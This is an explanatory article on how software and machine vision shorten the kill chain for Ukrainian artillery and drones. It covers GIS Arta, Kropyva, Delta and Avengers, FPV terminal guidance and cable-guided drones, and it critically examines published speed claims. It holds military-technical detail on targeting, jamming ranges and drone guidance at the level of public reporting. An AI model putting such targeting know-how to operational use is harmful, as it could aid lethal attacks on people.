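# AI and the speed of drone and artillery targeting in Ukraine's war

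## The kill chain and why minutes matter in Ukraine

Russia's war against Ukraine began in 2014 with the seizure of Crimea and fighting in the eastern Donbas region, and grew into a full-scale invasion in February 2022. Throughout the war, Ukrainian forces have used software to shorten the time between seeing a target and hitting it. At first the software mostly relayed information, for example by putting sightings on a shared digital map or sending coordinates to gun crews. More recently, Ukrainian units have added machine vision, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that interprets images, to pick out targets in drone video and to steer small attack drones when jamming cuts them off from their pilots. AI's contribution to the speed is hard to establish because better networks and changes in who may give the order also shorten the process.

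The kill chain is soldiers' term for the sequence from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), General Ronald Fogleman, the US Air Force chief of staff, predicted in October 1996 that early in the 21st century it would be possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. The Air Force later added "engage" and "assess", which led to the usual six-step version.

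### Six steps and their sum

The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines each step for air operations, but the definitions fit artillery well enough. A howitzer under the trees at the edge of a field can serve as an example.

- **Find:** a drone operator sees a flash there and reports a possible target.
- **Fix:** the operator looks closer, decides that the shape under the netting is a gun and not a decoy, and works out its position precisely enough to shoot at.
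- **Track:** the drone keeps the gun in view. If the operator loses it, someone has to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.
- **Target:** a commander picks a weapon, checks the rules of engagement, the position of friendly troops and the danger to civilians, and obtains approval to fire.
- **Engage:** the order goes to a battery, the crew aims and fires, and the shells fly.
- **Assess:** the drone operator watches where they land, and the commander decides whether to fire again.

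Artillery crews often have to repeat the last two steps. Wind, barrel wear and ammunition temperature shift where shells land. Crews without good data on these factors fire a few rounds, see where they land and correct their aim, and each correction adds the full flight time of another shell.

The total time is at most the sum of the steps:

T = t(find) + t(fix) + t(track) + t(target) + t(engage) + t(assess)

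The total is "at most" the sum because steps can overlap. An armed drone that spots a target itself can find and fix it almost at once, and tracking normally continues while the commander decides. If the step times simply add up, and a step that takes a share *s* of the total T becomes *k* times faster, the new total is T × (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*), so the saving cannot exceed *s*, however large *k* becomes.

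Suppose a fire mission (an order to a gun, mortar or launcher to engage a given target) takes 30 minutes from detection to impact: 4 minutes to identify and locate the target, 20 to get approval and a free battery, nearly 5 to pass the data and aim the guns, and a little over 1 for the flight. Software that identified and located the target instantly would save 4 minutes, leaving 26. Halving the wait for approval and a battery would save 10. The US Air Force notes that the target step, which includes approval, can be the longest of the kill chain's six steps.

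The proportions change in a fast chain. In *Unmanned Aerial Systems as a Catalyst for Artillery Kill Chain Compression*, Havlík, Mušinka and colleagues (2026) used video time codes and expert estimates to time five cases from the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. They put the average at 15–25 seconds from detection to identification, 20–35 from identification to decision, and 30–50 from decision to strike. At the midpoints of those ranges, eliminating the decision interval would save just under a third of the total time. In several of the cases, however, the weapon was an armed drone or a loitering munition (a drone that circles, then dives on its target) already in the air when the decision came, so these are not really artillery times.

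### Three ways to save time

One way to shorten the kill chain is to move data faster. Grau and Bartles (2018), in *The Russian Reconnaissance Fire Complex Comes of Age*, found that Russian drones of the time did not communicate directly with the batteries' fire-control posts. The drone's operators worked out the coordinates and passed them to observers in an artillery reconnaissance vehicle, who passed them on. A direct link removes that relay, but people still make all the same judgements. Much of the work of Ukraine's best-known systems, the shared map Delta and the fire-mission tool GIS Arta, is moving data faster in this way.

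Faster approval also saves time, and it may need no technology. *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, a commentary by Sam Cranny-Evans for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, gives two examples from Russian military journals. One officer skipped the artillery commander and sent requests straight to the battery commanders. Another commander formed "improvised mortar platoons" from ordinary infantry, which gave the unit three mortars that could fire without further clearance. An army can also respond faster by keeping some guns idle. The briefing *A Russia revolution* reports that in 2022 Russian artillery units commonly held at least one battery out of the close fight so that it could fire back at enemy guns.

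The remaining way to speed up targeting is to automate judgement, and it is the only one that is AI in the strict sense. Software makes decisions that a person would otherwise have to make, such as whether a blur in a video frame is a howitzer or which of twenty sightings to shell next.

Accounts of the war tend to group three changes together: placing sensors beside shooters, delegating authority to fire, and using automated or semi-automated battle management. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* describes Ukrainian forces using all three to cut cycles of hours or days to "minutes or even seconds", but does not say how much time each saved. The first two require no AI. The US military was already pursuing similar speeds in the 1999 air war over Kosovo. A US spy plane could photograph a new target and beam the image to California for analysis. The result then went to a command centre in Italy, which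 directed aircraft already circling nearby. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that this sometimes took as little as 12 minutes, and that General John Jumper wanted less than 10 minutes between the order to scan and bombs hitting the target.

Faster targeting carries risks, whatever makes it faster. The US Air Force warns that shortening the decision leaves less time for coordination, with risks that include friendly fire, harm to civilians and wasted munitions. In Nagorno-Karabakh on 30 September 2020, for example, Azerbaijani forces detected what looked like a valuable air defence system, attacked without looking closely, and used precision munitions on decoys.

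### Why minutes count

Coordinates become useless once the target moves away from them. Even if a gun fires without delay, the target can move while the shell is in flight. According to RUSI's commentary, a 155 mm shell, the standard Western heavy calibre, takes 75 seconds to fly 25 km. A truck driving at 30 km/h covers more than 600 metres in that time. Software cannot shorten the flight, but using a closer gun or a drone already overhead avoids such a long wait.

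Delay matters much less against a trench or a town, and an army with enough shells can make up for old or imprecise information by covering the whole area. Soviet artillery tables called for twelve 122 mm howitzers to fire 600 rounds in 15 minutes at infantry spread across 33 hectares. This approach has become harder to sustain. *Ukraine at War* (Watling and Reynolds, 2022) reported that in mid-2022 Russia was firing about 20,000 152 mm shells a day and Ukraine 6,000. In 2026, Forces News' *Ukraine 'can't concentrate' forces due to Russia's precision warfare, expert says* put the figures at 10,000–15,000 for Russia and 3,000–4,000 for Ukraine.

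Minutes matter to artillery crews because firing gives away their position. The longer a battery stays put afterward, the more time the enemy has to complete the kill chain against it. Early in the full-scale war, Russian crews could often take that risk without being hit. Watling and Reynolds, who interviewed Ukrainian personnel and examined captured equipment, found that Russian batteries often did not relocate after a fire mission, and that Russian electronic warfare (the jamming or deceiving of radio and navigation signals) was denying Ukraine a kill chain fast enough to destroy them. Staying put later became riskier, and Ukrainian soldiers told Cranny-Evans that Russian artillery units now waited up to 12–15 km behind the front, came forward only to fire, and withdrew as quickly as they could.

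The Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, put Ukrainian gunners under the same pressure. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) cites the pro-Russian tracking site LostArmour, which documented just over 1,800 Lancet strikes in 2024, about 1,300 of them against artillery, including rocket launchers. Driving off after firing was no longer safe, because a Lancet could catch the gun on the road. Crews began moving between "cold" hides, where the gun sheltered between missions, and several "hot" hides, from which it fired.

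Havlík and colleagues turn this into the rule that a firing position must not exist for longer than the enemy's kill chain takes, which they put at 60–90 seconds. The principle is sound, but the figure does not apply to every threat. It comes largely from weapons that were already airborne, whereas a shell fired from 25 km away would spend most or all of that time in flight.

### The Russian baseline

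Russian forces achieved short targeting times largely without AI. In the 1980s, Soviet theorists developed the reconnaissance-strike complex, which was meant to link long-range missiles and aircraft to real-time intelligence, and the reconnaissance-fire complex, which was meant to do the same for tactical artillery. After the Soviet collapse, Russia revived the reconnaissance-fire complex around Strelets, a hand-held computer that soldiers use to report targets and communicate. Russia fielded Strelets in large numbers from 2011.

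Grau and Bartles quote a Russian general, Vadim Marusin, who said the cycle from reconnaissance to engagement now took "literally 10 seconds". A shell takes longer than that to reach all but the nearest targets, so his claim can only cover the time needed to pass data to the guns. The same paper gives a more believable figure from exercises in the southern Urals, where it took three to four minutes to go from detection to engagement.

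Combat in the Donbas in 2014–15 seemed to confirm this. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans write that Russian units at Debaltseve and Donetsk Airport routinely closed their kill chains within minutes. These units were small battalion groups with an unusually large share of their own artillery and reconnaissance, and they fought in a confined area that Russia could saturate with sensors.

The method broke down when Russia tried it across a whole country. Ukrainian soldiers who came under fire in 2022 recalled a lag of nearly three hours between detection and shelling, though they could only guess when the enemy had first seen them. Russian sources reported frequent delays of up to four hours for artillery missions, according to Federico Borsari's *Adaptation Under Fire*, a study for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington. Borsari blames too few drones, slow handling of intelligence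 and broken communications, and adds that most army units either lacked Strelets or misused it. Watling and Reynolds write that because secure radios and trained operators were scarce, crews fell back on mobile phones and control of the guns moved up to senior officers who knew the systems, which slowed the chain further.

Yet some Russian fire in the same months was very fast, and in one case it hit a Ukrainian battery that was still getting its bearings. Ukrainian artillery crews told Watling and Reynolds that the speed depended on how the Russians had found the target. When a drone had identified it, accurate fire arrived 3 to 5 minutes later. When the Russians had located it by radar, sound or radio emissions, the fire took about half an hour and was inaccurate. RUSI's commentary reports similar times, with cycles of three minutes when the system works and 30 in other cases, and calls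 three minutes "essentially the limit of what is physically possible". It does not say exactly when the cycle starts and ends. If the three minutes end at impact on a target 25 km away, the flight takes about 40 per cent of them and leaves 105 seconds for everything else. In a 30-minute cycle, the flight takes about 4 per cent.

The tenfold difference came mainly from having a drone over the target, whose operator could see what was there and correct the fire as it landed. Russia later improved in a similar way. In *Meatgrinder* (2023), Watling and Reynolds described several drones at a time directly supporting commanders who had the authority to fire, with Strelets connecting them. Borsari also points to mass purchases of drones, ordinary smartphones and Starlink satellite terminals. Automated guidance appeared on the Lancet around the end of 2023, after the fast artillery cycles had been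 documented. Crews had cut the artillery cycle to a few minutes with a drone, a radio and an officer who had the authority to approve fire, which weakens any claim that AI was responsible for that speed.

According to a 2024 article for the US Army's training command, TRADOC, Russia still struggled to deliver precise fire on moving targets at the scale its own principles implied. The weaknesses the article identified included poor integration of sensors with shooters and a lack of human analysis, which left Russian forces open to deception.

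### The war as a laboratory

Commentators often call Ukraine a laboratory, meaning that soldiers try tools in combat and developers revise them quickly. The page for *Drones and AI on the Ukrainian Battlefield*, a podcast episode from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, opens with a quotation calling it "sort of a laboratory for what the future of warfare" could look like. There are no controlled experiments comparing strikes on the same target with and without the software. *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* describes a repeating cycle of development, combat testing and modification, in which front-line users report directly to the volunteers, start-ups and brigade workshops that build the equipment. This has cut development times from years to months. According to the article, most of the novelty lies in new uses for existing civilian technology.

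The enemy also adapts, so an advantage may not last long. A Ukrainian soldier recalled that Russia brought in hundreds of drone operators near Pokrovsk in 2024, and that their drones used a radio frequency Ukrainian jammers were not ready for. Several villages had fallen by the time the defenders adapted.

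## How software passes a target to a gun or a drone

In 2014, volunteers in eastern Ukraine began flying reconnaissance drones to help the artillery aim. Each sighting went through a chain of radio calls, and the target was often gone before a gun could fire. Yaroslav Honchar, a co-founder of the volunteers' group, Aerorozvidka, described the problem in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (Méheut and Konovalova, 2026), a New York Times report. Ukrainian programmers have since replaced most of those calls with software. GIS Arta and Kropyva send a target to guns that can hit it, while Delta puts the target on a map that many units share.

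### GIS Arta

New America's *How Ukraine's "Uber for Artillery" is Leading the Software War Against Russia* (2023) traces GIS Arta (Geographic Information System Art for Artillery) to Yaroslav Sherstyuk, an artillery officer who had taught himself to program. In 2013 he wrote ArtOS, which calculated how to aim a gun from the range and the weather, and a smartphone version spread among crews. Sherstyuk withdrew the app from the Android app store when Russia invaded Crimea in 2014, and the military began distributing it to artillery units. GIS Arta developed from ArtOS with some British help. Techsvet's *Říká se mu „dělostřelecký Uber"*, a Czech article, credits British digital-mapping firms and dates the army's use of the system to May 2014.

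Target reports come from drones, laser rangefinders, satellite images, observers with smartphones, and counter-battery radars, which detect incoming shells and locate the guns that fired them. Users connect by phone, tablet or laptop, over military radio, the mobile network or Starlink satellite internet.

The software matches targets to weapons roughly as a taxi app matches passengers to drivers, hence the nickname "Uber for artillery". Gun crews mark themselves as available. When a user selects a target, the software finds the batteries within range and takes account of which ammunition suits the target. For example, a mortar team might be assigned to fire on soldiers in the open, and a howitzer on a vehicle. GlobalData's *How radars, reconnaissance and software are shaping the artillery war in Ukraine* says requests go to the nearest available weapon. Accounts differ on whether the user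 or the software makes the final choice. New America describes a screen that highlights suitable batteries for the user. Kim's *Ukraine Destroys Russian Troops with 'Uber App' Program*, a Korean summary of a May 2022 report in The Times of London, says the program selects the weapon itself.

GIS Arta takes over one judgement, which gun should fire, but neither version needs machine learning to make it. A programmer can write the whole rule in advance: remove the guns that are busy, out of range or wrongly armed, then sort the rest by distance. New America describes this as an algorithm that optimises across target type, position and range, and none of these three accounts mentions a model trained on data.

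Because each gun receives its target over the network, several guns can fire at one target from different places, and the software can time their shots so that the shells land together. GlobalData contrasts this with the Russian doctrine of massing guns and firing them uniformly. A lone gun is a poorer target than a battery in one field, and it can leave within minutes without disrupting the others.

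GIS Arta became famous after Russian forces lost an estimated 73 tanks and armoured vehicles trying to cross the Siverskyi Donets river in May 2022. One of its developers, identified only as Volodymyr, confirmed that it had held information on the crossing and assigned targets to weapons, but he was more careful than much of the coverage and would not say it was the only system in use.

### From 20 minutes to 45 seconds

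Most accounts of GIS Arta say that it cut a 20-minute process to about a minute or less, but they do not always describe the same process. Isegoria's *No Western artillery system is as capable* (2022), a blog post quoting a news article, gives the best-known version of this claim. In Euromaidan Press' *NATO calls new software developed by Ukrainian Army an “Artillery Uber”* (2022), a NATO official compares crews of the Panzerhaubitze 2000, a German self-propelled howitzer.

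| Account | What it times | Before | With GIS Arta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, from The Times, May 2022 | Receiving the enemy's location to starting the attack | 20 minutes | 1–2 minutes |
| GlobalData, June 2022 | Response to "some" requests for fire | 20 minutes | Under a minute |
| Isegoria, July 2022 | Entering coordinates and firing | 20 minutes | 30–45 seconds |
| Euromaidan Press, July 2022 | Preparing a howitzer to fire | 20 minutes (German and Dutch crews) | 50 seconds |
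| New America, May 2023 | Target acquisition to fire mission | Not given | 30–45 seconds at best |

Kim's summary gives 20 minutes as the usual delay, Isegoria's gives it as a typical figure for artillery in general, and the NATO official gives it as the time German and Dutch crews need. None of the five accounts includes a sample of timed missions. New America's interval ends when a gun is given its fire mission, before the crew aims and shoots. The lower figures are believable for passing an order to a crew already in position, but they are not evidence that a shell lands 45 seconds after a drone finds a target.

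Adding the shell's 75-second flight to a target 25 km away makes the gain much smaller. If processing falls from 20 minutes to 45 seconds, the improvement up to impact is

(1,200 + 75) / (45 + 75) = 1,275 / 120 ≈ 10.6

or about tenfold. Comparing the processing times alone gives 1,200 / 45, or nearly 27-fold. Even instant processing could not do better than 17-fold at that range. With the 1–2 minutes from The Times, the gain is between six- and tenfold. All of this assumes that nothing else takes time. If a commander needs another ten minutes to approve the strike in both cases, the total falls from about 31 minutes to 12, a gain of only 2.6 times.

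A more recent figure has clearer end points. A battalion chief of staff in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps told Méheut and Konovalova that the time from a unit's report of an enemy position to the first artillery rounds had fallen from at least 20 minutes to between three and five. Méheut and Konovalova credit Delta with the change, not GIS Arta. With a 75-second shell flight added to both the old and new times, the process is three to five times as fast. This is one officer's estimate, but it is a better guide than the 45 seconds because it covers a complete request for fire in a working unit.

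It is also close to the time that Watling and Reynolds reported for Russian gunners in 2022, who did not use Delta. With a drone over the target, the Russians took 3 to 5 minutes, although that interval ended when the shells arrived.

Figures like these easily change meaning when other outlets repeat them. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine cuts drone strike loop to 3–5 minutes* applied the Khartiia officer's artillery figure to drones.

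Gunners also widely use a similar tool, Kropyva ("nettle"). The volunteer group Army SOS built it after asking soldiers in 2014 what they needed. A user marks an enemy position on a tablet, and the app sends it to nearby guns and coordinates their fire. The Swiss military writer Adrien Fontanellaz credits Kropyva with cutting the time to deploy a howitzer battery by 80%, to three minutes. By his figures, the time to engage an unplanned target fell by two-thirds, to one minute, and the time to open counter-battery fire fell by 90%, to 30 seconds.

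Those ratios imply that crews had previously needed 15 minutes, three minutes and five minutes. A three-minute baseline for an unplanned target is hard to reconcile with the 20 minutes in accounts of GIS Arta, unless Fontanellaz is timing a shorter part of the process. He does not define the intervals, so the figures cannot be used to compare the two apps.

### Delta, Vezha and Avengers

Delta started as a shared digital map on which soldiers could pin a target for others to see. CEPA's online journal dates the early version to 2015, while CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* dates it to 2016. (CJADC2 is a long-delayed Pentagon plan to connect the data of all US forces and their allies.) Honchar said that NATO financed the work, but the Ukrainian army largely resisted Delta for years and kept using paper maps and radios.

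That changed with the full-scale invasion. In early 2022, when Russian forces had almost surrounded Kyiv, Honchar used Delta at a headquarters there to combine intelligence into a picture of the Russian advance, including tips from civilians who saw tanks drive past their homes. The Ministry of Defence took over the system in 2023. By August 2025, the armed forces were using it at every level, according to Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* (2025). RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026) reported that by October 2026 troops had logged more than 3 million strike missions in Delta's planning module, a count that does not show how many hit their targets.

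Each marker on the map has a record with a classification, an image and the source of the report, so that a user can contact whoever saw the target. One officer showed Méheut and Konovalova the entry for a Russian howitzer, which listed when it was first sighted, how often Ukrainian units had attacked it, and which units they were. With this history, the next crew can avoid hitting a wreck or repeating a failed approach, which saves ammunition and drones even when it does not make any single strike faster.

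Vezha ("tower") adds live video. A Territorial Defence battalion originally wrote it, and the ministry's developers connected it to Delta in 2024. Operators watch feeds from many drones at once and mark what they see directly on the Delta map.

Avengers, the part that uses machine learning, searches those feeds for military equipment. People first label vehicles in a large set of images, and a model learns from the labels to recognise similar objects in new video. Digital State, a Ukrainian government site, calls this image set the world's largest manually labelled dataset of enemy military hardware. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* (2026) reports that the defence ministry counts more than 50,000 video streams a month from unmanned systems along the front.

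Britain signed an agreement in August 2026 giving it access to the Avengers database to train models, according to Rozouvan (2026) in *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*. Germany is set to adopt Delta without getting Ukraine's combat data, according to Mukhina (2026) in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*.

In September 2024, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly* that Avengers was detecting 12,000 pieces of equipment a week. That is about 1,700 a day, though some may be the same vehicle filmed by several drones. CSIS reported at about the same time that soldiers were entering more than 600,000 enemy objects a month into Delta. Avengers' detections, at roughly 52,000 a month, would equal about 9 per cent of that. The categories differ, because soldiers also report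 things such as trenches, but people evidently entered most of what was on Delta's map.

The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's newer figures measure performance rather than volume. *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* states that Avengers can identify 70 per cent of enemy vehicles and equipment in video streams and detect a single item in 2.2 seconds. The 70 per cent figure implies that it misses three in ten, but does not measure false alarms, which add to the work of the people checking its detections.

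The 2.2 seconds also do not show how much time Avengers saves. The model might be a few seconds quicker than an operator who is already watching a feed closely, but if nobody is watching, the vehicle would probably drive past unnoticed without it. The main benefit is probably finding more targets, which average strike time would not capture.

### One target, from alert to shooter

*Borrow What Works* (Andreasen, 2026), written for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describes how these parts fit together. Andreasen, a US Army helicopter instructor, spent six months with the international group that supports Ukraine's forces. He observed elements of the process, so the scene he describes may combine several events.

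An operator has 30 live feeds open in Vezha, chosen from a larger pool because they cover the current fight. An alert flashes beside one of them because Avengers has detected a probable vehicle in video from another unit's drone. A person looks at the image and classifies the object only as specifically as the evidence allows, perhaps as "howitzer" or as "unknown", then publishes it to a Delta layer, a set of markers that authorised users can display on the map.

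The marker appears with coordinates, a time, an image and the name of the account that reported it. The vehicle is in the operator's own area and within range of a weapon there. The local commander has already delegated the authority to engage, so nobody has to wait for headquarters to approve a request. The strike crew can ask the drone crew directly by secure chat whether the vehicle is still moving.

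According to Andreasen, the same report in the US Army would typically go from the drone crew up to an intelligence section and a headquarters, then to a cell that assigns a weapon, and then back down. Soldiers often retype coordinates from one program into another along the way. Delta removes much of that retyping and lets people work at the same time. While the drone crew keeps watching, an analyst can refine the identification and a strike crew can check whether the target is in range.

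In this sequence, AI only draws a person's attention to a feed. A person decides what the object is, the network carries the record, and an earlier decision by the commander removes the wait for approval. Andreasen does not time the steps, so his account cannot show which one saves the most time. He regards the lesson for the US Army as organisational. Modern War Institute's *From Collection to Decision* similarly finds that the decisive feature is how soldiers share targets, rather than the system's architecture.

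Méheut and Konovalova saw the process run less smoothly in an underground command post. Software automatically detected a Russian soldier running along a tree line, and a frame around him flashed red on the drone feed. A duty officer logged the coordinates in a computer, a marker appeared on the map for every unit nearby, and within minutes three attack drones were in the air. The first one missed. The officer then sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

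### From 72 hours to two minutes

Lieutenant Colonel Yurii Myronenko, Ukraine's deputy defence minister for innovation, made a much larger claim for Delta to Business Insider in November 2025. *Ukraine's Digital Battle Mgmt Tool Can Spot, Target, Strike In 2 Minutes*, a repost of the article (Epstein, 2025), reports his claim that Ukrainian forces on average used to need "as much as 72 hours" after detecting a target to pass on the data for a strike, and that Delta cut this to around two minutes.

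The interval ends when the data reach the unit that will strike. Business Insider's headline, preserved in Briefly's *Ukraine's digital war tool cut the time between finding and striking*, and the article's opening both gave the strike itself as the end point instead.

Myronenko's own figures for individual weapons rule out that reading in most cases. An FPV drone (a small attack drone flown through its camera) needs at least three minutes from launch to target, so the total is at least five minutes when the two minutes for the data are included. A 155 mm howitzer can fire within a few minutes of receiving a command if its crew is set up and ready, and the shell's flight takes additional time. Long-range drones and missiles may need 30 minutes to several hours of planning and preparation before launch. A strike within two minutes of detection is possible only if a weapon is already in the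 air or a loaded gun is close by.

How much faster relay shortens the total time from detection to launch depends heavily on the weapon. Cutting relay time from 72 hours to two minutes is a 2,160-fold reduction. If a long-range weapon still takes three hours to prepare, the total falls from 75 hours to just over three, or about 25-fold.

The 72-hour starting figure is also doubtful as an average, because "as much as" describes a maximum. Three days may be realistic for some intelligence. NDTV, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, cites a Ukrainian fighter as saying that target information from human sources takes at least two days of central review. A drone crew calling artillery did not have to wait for that review, and the Khartiia officer's "before" figure for artillery was 20 minutes. The two figures probably describe different routes to a strike, and Delta's gain on the artillery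 route is far smaller.

Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes*, about a tool called Target Hub, also gives the three-day figure. When a scout reports a target in Delta, Target Hub lists the friendly units available to hit it. GIS Arta does much the same job for guns.

### Where the process still slows down

All of these times depend on a working connection. Delta runs on servers abroad, which protects it from Russian missiles but causes trouble where the internet is poor. CSIS credits Starlink with easing the problem. Lyuba Shipovich, who heads the Ukrainian technology organisation Dignitas, told CEPA's journal that Delta and Kropyva can also work offline. A soldier without a connection may still be able to read a saved map but cannot send a new sighting to other units over the network until the connection returns.

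Not all of these systems work together fully. According to CSIS, Delta and Kropyva shared data in late 2024 but were not fully integrated. Delta connects to TOPAZ, the Polish fire-control system on Krab howitzers and Rak mortars in Ukrainian service. Some units have continued to build their own tools. In June 2026, the 7th Rapid Response Corps announced a separate artillery command system (*“Prometheus” brings firepower*, 2026). When two programs do not exchange data, someone has to copy the target from one to the other, which loses some of the time the software saved.

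Human review also takes time, but the Modern War Institute account gives good reasons to keep it. An outdated coordinate or a weak identification can send a working drone to the wrong place. Systems that search for, select and attack targets on their own remain uncommon. Since Delta never deletes data, its users must also judge whether a marker is still current. Andreasen wants American units that adopt such a system to practise with outdated tracks, duplicate reports, decoys and compromised accounts, and to measure the time from detection to a correct decision to engage.

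## How an FPV strike works and what terminal guidance adds

Delta can give a drone crew a target within minutes, but the crew must then hit it. At short range, the crew usually sends an FPV drone, which carries an explosive charge into the target. Most FPV drones miss, so how long a strike takes depends heavily on how many the crew has to send. Terminal guidance can reduce that number by using onboard software to steer the drone over the last part of its flight to a target the operator has chosen.

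### From sighting to impact

Another drone usually finds the FPV drone's target. In a strike that CEPA described, a reconnaissance drone detected a Russian soldier leaving a tree line, and when it zoomed in, a vehicle appeared on the operator's screen. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, ordered a strike. An attack drone took off about 20 km from the target. Its radio link was patchy, but the guidance software kept its lock on the vehicle until the drone dived. Other drones followed to confirm the hit.

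The pilot of an ordinary FPV drone needs a lot of help. Jajcay's *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025) draws on six months as a volunteer with a Ukrainian FPV team in 2024 and 2025. The pilot wears goggles that show the view from the drone's front camera. The team's drones had no compass or satellite navigation, so the pilot relied on knowing the terrain and on spoken directions from a navigator, who usually had the FPV drone's video and pictures from the reconnaissance drones tracking the target. Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, quotes a Ukrainian drone maker who also lists a driver, a technician, a munitions specialist and a commander in the crew. Some missions need a second crew to fly a relay drone.

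In the best conditions, Jajcay's team took about 15 minutes from the request to the strike. Flying could account for most of that, since a drone needs ten minutes to cover 10 km at 60 km/h, a speed one of Molloy's interviewees mentions. Conditions were often worse. Up to a dozen teams competed for a handful of radio channels, and a crew could wait half an hour for one. Ukraine's own jamming sometimes grounded the team for hours, and about a quarter of the drones had a fault that kept them from taking off.

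### Why the link fails near the target

A drone's main weakness in flight is its radio link. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Russian troops protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that block signals within roughly 200–300 m. The pilot of a drone flying at 60 km/h therefore loses control for the last 12 to 18 seconds, when small corrections matter most. Larger jammers disrupt much wider areas.

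Terrain can break the link even without jamming. As the drone descends, hills and buildings come between it and the pilot, who may be 10 km away. Jajcay's team sometimes worked around this by flying the drone higher, pointing it at the target and letting momentum carry it the rest of the way, but this method is poorly suited to hitting a doorway or a basement entrance. A relay drone can pass the signal over an obstacle, but crews do not always have one.

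CSIS also lists signal delays of two to three seconds. A truck at 30 km/h moves 17 to 25 metres in that time, so a pilot who steers at the truck on the screen aims at a spot it has already left. Delays that long presumably affect only some flights, since skilled pilots do hit moving vehicles.

Pilots also make mistakes. FPV drones were developed from racing and aerobatic models, which are agile but unstable and cannot really hover. Jajcay saw experienced pilots crash into trees and power lines. The time needed to reach a moving target also depends on the direction of approach. A drone flying at 60 km/h takes 12 seconds to close the last 100 metres if it is chasing a truck driving at 30 km/h, but four seconds if the two meet head-on.

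### What the software takes over

With terminal guidance, the pilot flies the drone until the target is in view, confirms it and switches on the lock, after which the software flies the drone. In a system that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS, a red square appeared around a moving truck. One algorithm tracked the truck from frame to frame while another controlled the drone, and a neural network kept refining the truck's outline. Because this processing happens on board, the drone can finish its approach even after it loses its link to the pilot.

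The drone must lock onto its target before jamming cuts the pilot's link. CSIS reports that the range of onboard target recognition has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. At 300 metres, the drone is already at the edge of a typical jamming bubble when it locks on. At 1 km, the pilot has another 700 metres, or 42 seconds at 60 km/h, to check the target before the drone enters the bubble. If a larger jammer cuts the link before the target comes into view, the pilot cannot confirm the target. Some systems can hold a steady course through a jammed area, but this helps only if the link returns on the other side.

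Terminal guidance does not choose the target. Automatic target recognition, software that detects, classifies and tracks objects in sensor data, helps the operator choose by marking likely vehicles or people. The two functions often come in one package, but software can track a patch of the image without identifying it as a tank. CSIS found that Ukrainian drones used recognition only in basic forms and that people still decided whether to engage. In September 2026, UNN's *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* likewise reported that AI could not yet fully replace the operator.

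Terminal guidance does not reliably hit a weak point. Operators told CSIS that they expected the drone to land within a "reasonable impact radius", close enough to hit a tank or a trench but perhaps not the thinnest part of the armour. The pilot of one widely used system can still adjust the aim slightly until the link drops. After that, the software alone steers the drone, and the strike may leave a tank damaged but still able to fight.

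Makers and users disagree about how well AI targeting handles moving targets. CSIS describes one system that can engage targets moving at up to 64 km/h and another that can engage them at up to 80 km/h. A soldier named Bohdan, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "still raw, unfinished tech" and worked poorly against a vehicle crossing uneven ground. Both accounts can be right, because a truck on an open road is much easier to track than one bouncing in and out of view.

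CSIS credits AI with spotting decoys that fool the human eye, but also lists inflatable tanks and camouflage among the things that confuse recognition software. Developers have to keep retraining their models as the enemy changes its disguises, so a model's performance against past decoys may be a poor guide to its performance against new ones.

The clearest benefit may be for inexperienced pilots. The standard Ukrainian course takes about five weeks, and Jajcay doubted that its graduates were ready. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use the autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day. Someone still has to fly the drone to within sight of the target, but the software takes over the final approach, which demands the quickest reactions.

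### Control by cable

A fibre-optic cable solves the jamming problem without AI. The drone unwinds a thin glass fibre as it flies, and the fibre carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. The cable also works where radio fails, so a pilot can fly down a hallway or into a basement and still choose exactly where to hit. Molloy dates the first documented Russian use to March 2024 and says Ukraine copied it a week later, although the Ukrainian drone maker she interviewed said his company had built one in 2022.

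The cable limits range and handling. In January 2026 these drones typically reached 15–25 km, though Molloy cites later reports of 40–50 km. The spool's weight leaves less capacity for the explosive charge, and the cable can snag on trees. In the overgrown parts of Russia's Kursk region, drones had to fly so slowly that Ukrainian soldiers shot them down with shotguns. Jajcay adds that cable-guided drones cannot easily circle a target or double back. He also reports that in 2025 one with 10 km of cable cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled drone of similar range. Several pilots he spoke to resisted using them.

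Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian industry had focused on last-mile targeting while Russia attached fibre-optic cables to drones and scaled that up. He said the cables proved "far more effective" than AI. This is plausible for crews that already fly well, because the cable removes most of the problems with the link between pilot and drone. But it does not help an unskilled pilot, and it makes the drone harder to fly.

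A pilot with the call sign Mex told the news site The Gaze that without AI guidance there was "absolutely no way" he could have hit an apparent tank about 20 km away. He was probably right about an ordinary radio-controlled drone, but by early 2026 that distance was within the usual range of drones controlled by cable.

### How often the drones hit

Individual strikes like those of Mex and Volkov show that guidance can work, but not how often it does. The Australian Army Research Centre warns that it is easy to generalize from such visible, exceptional cases to drones as a whole. Published hit rates are a better guide, though they vary widely.

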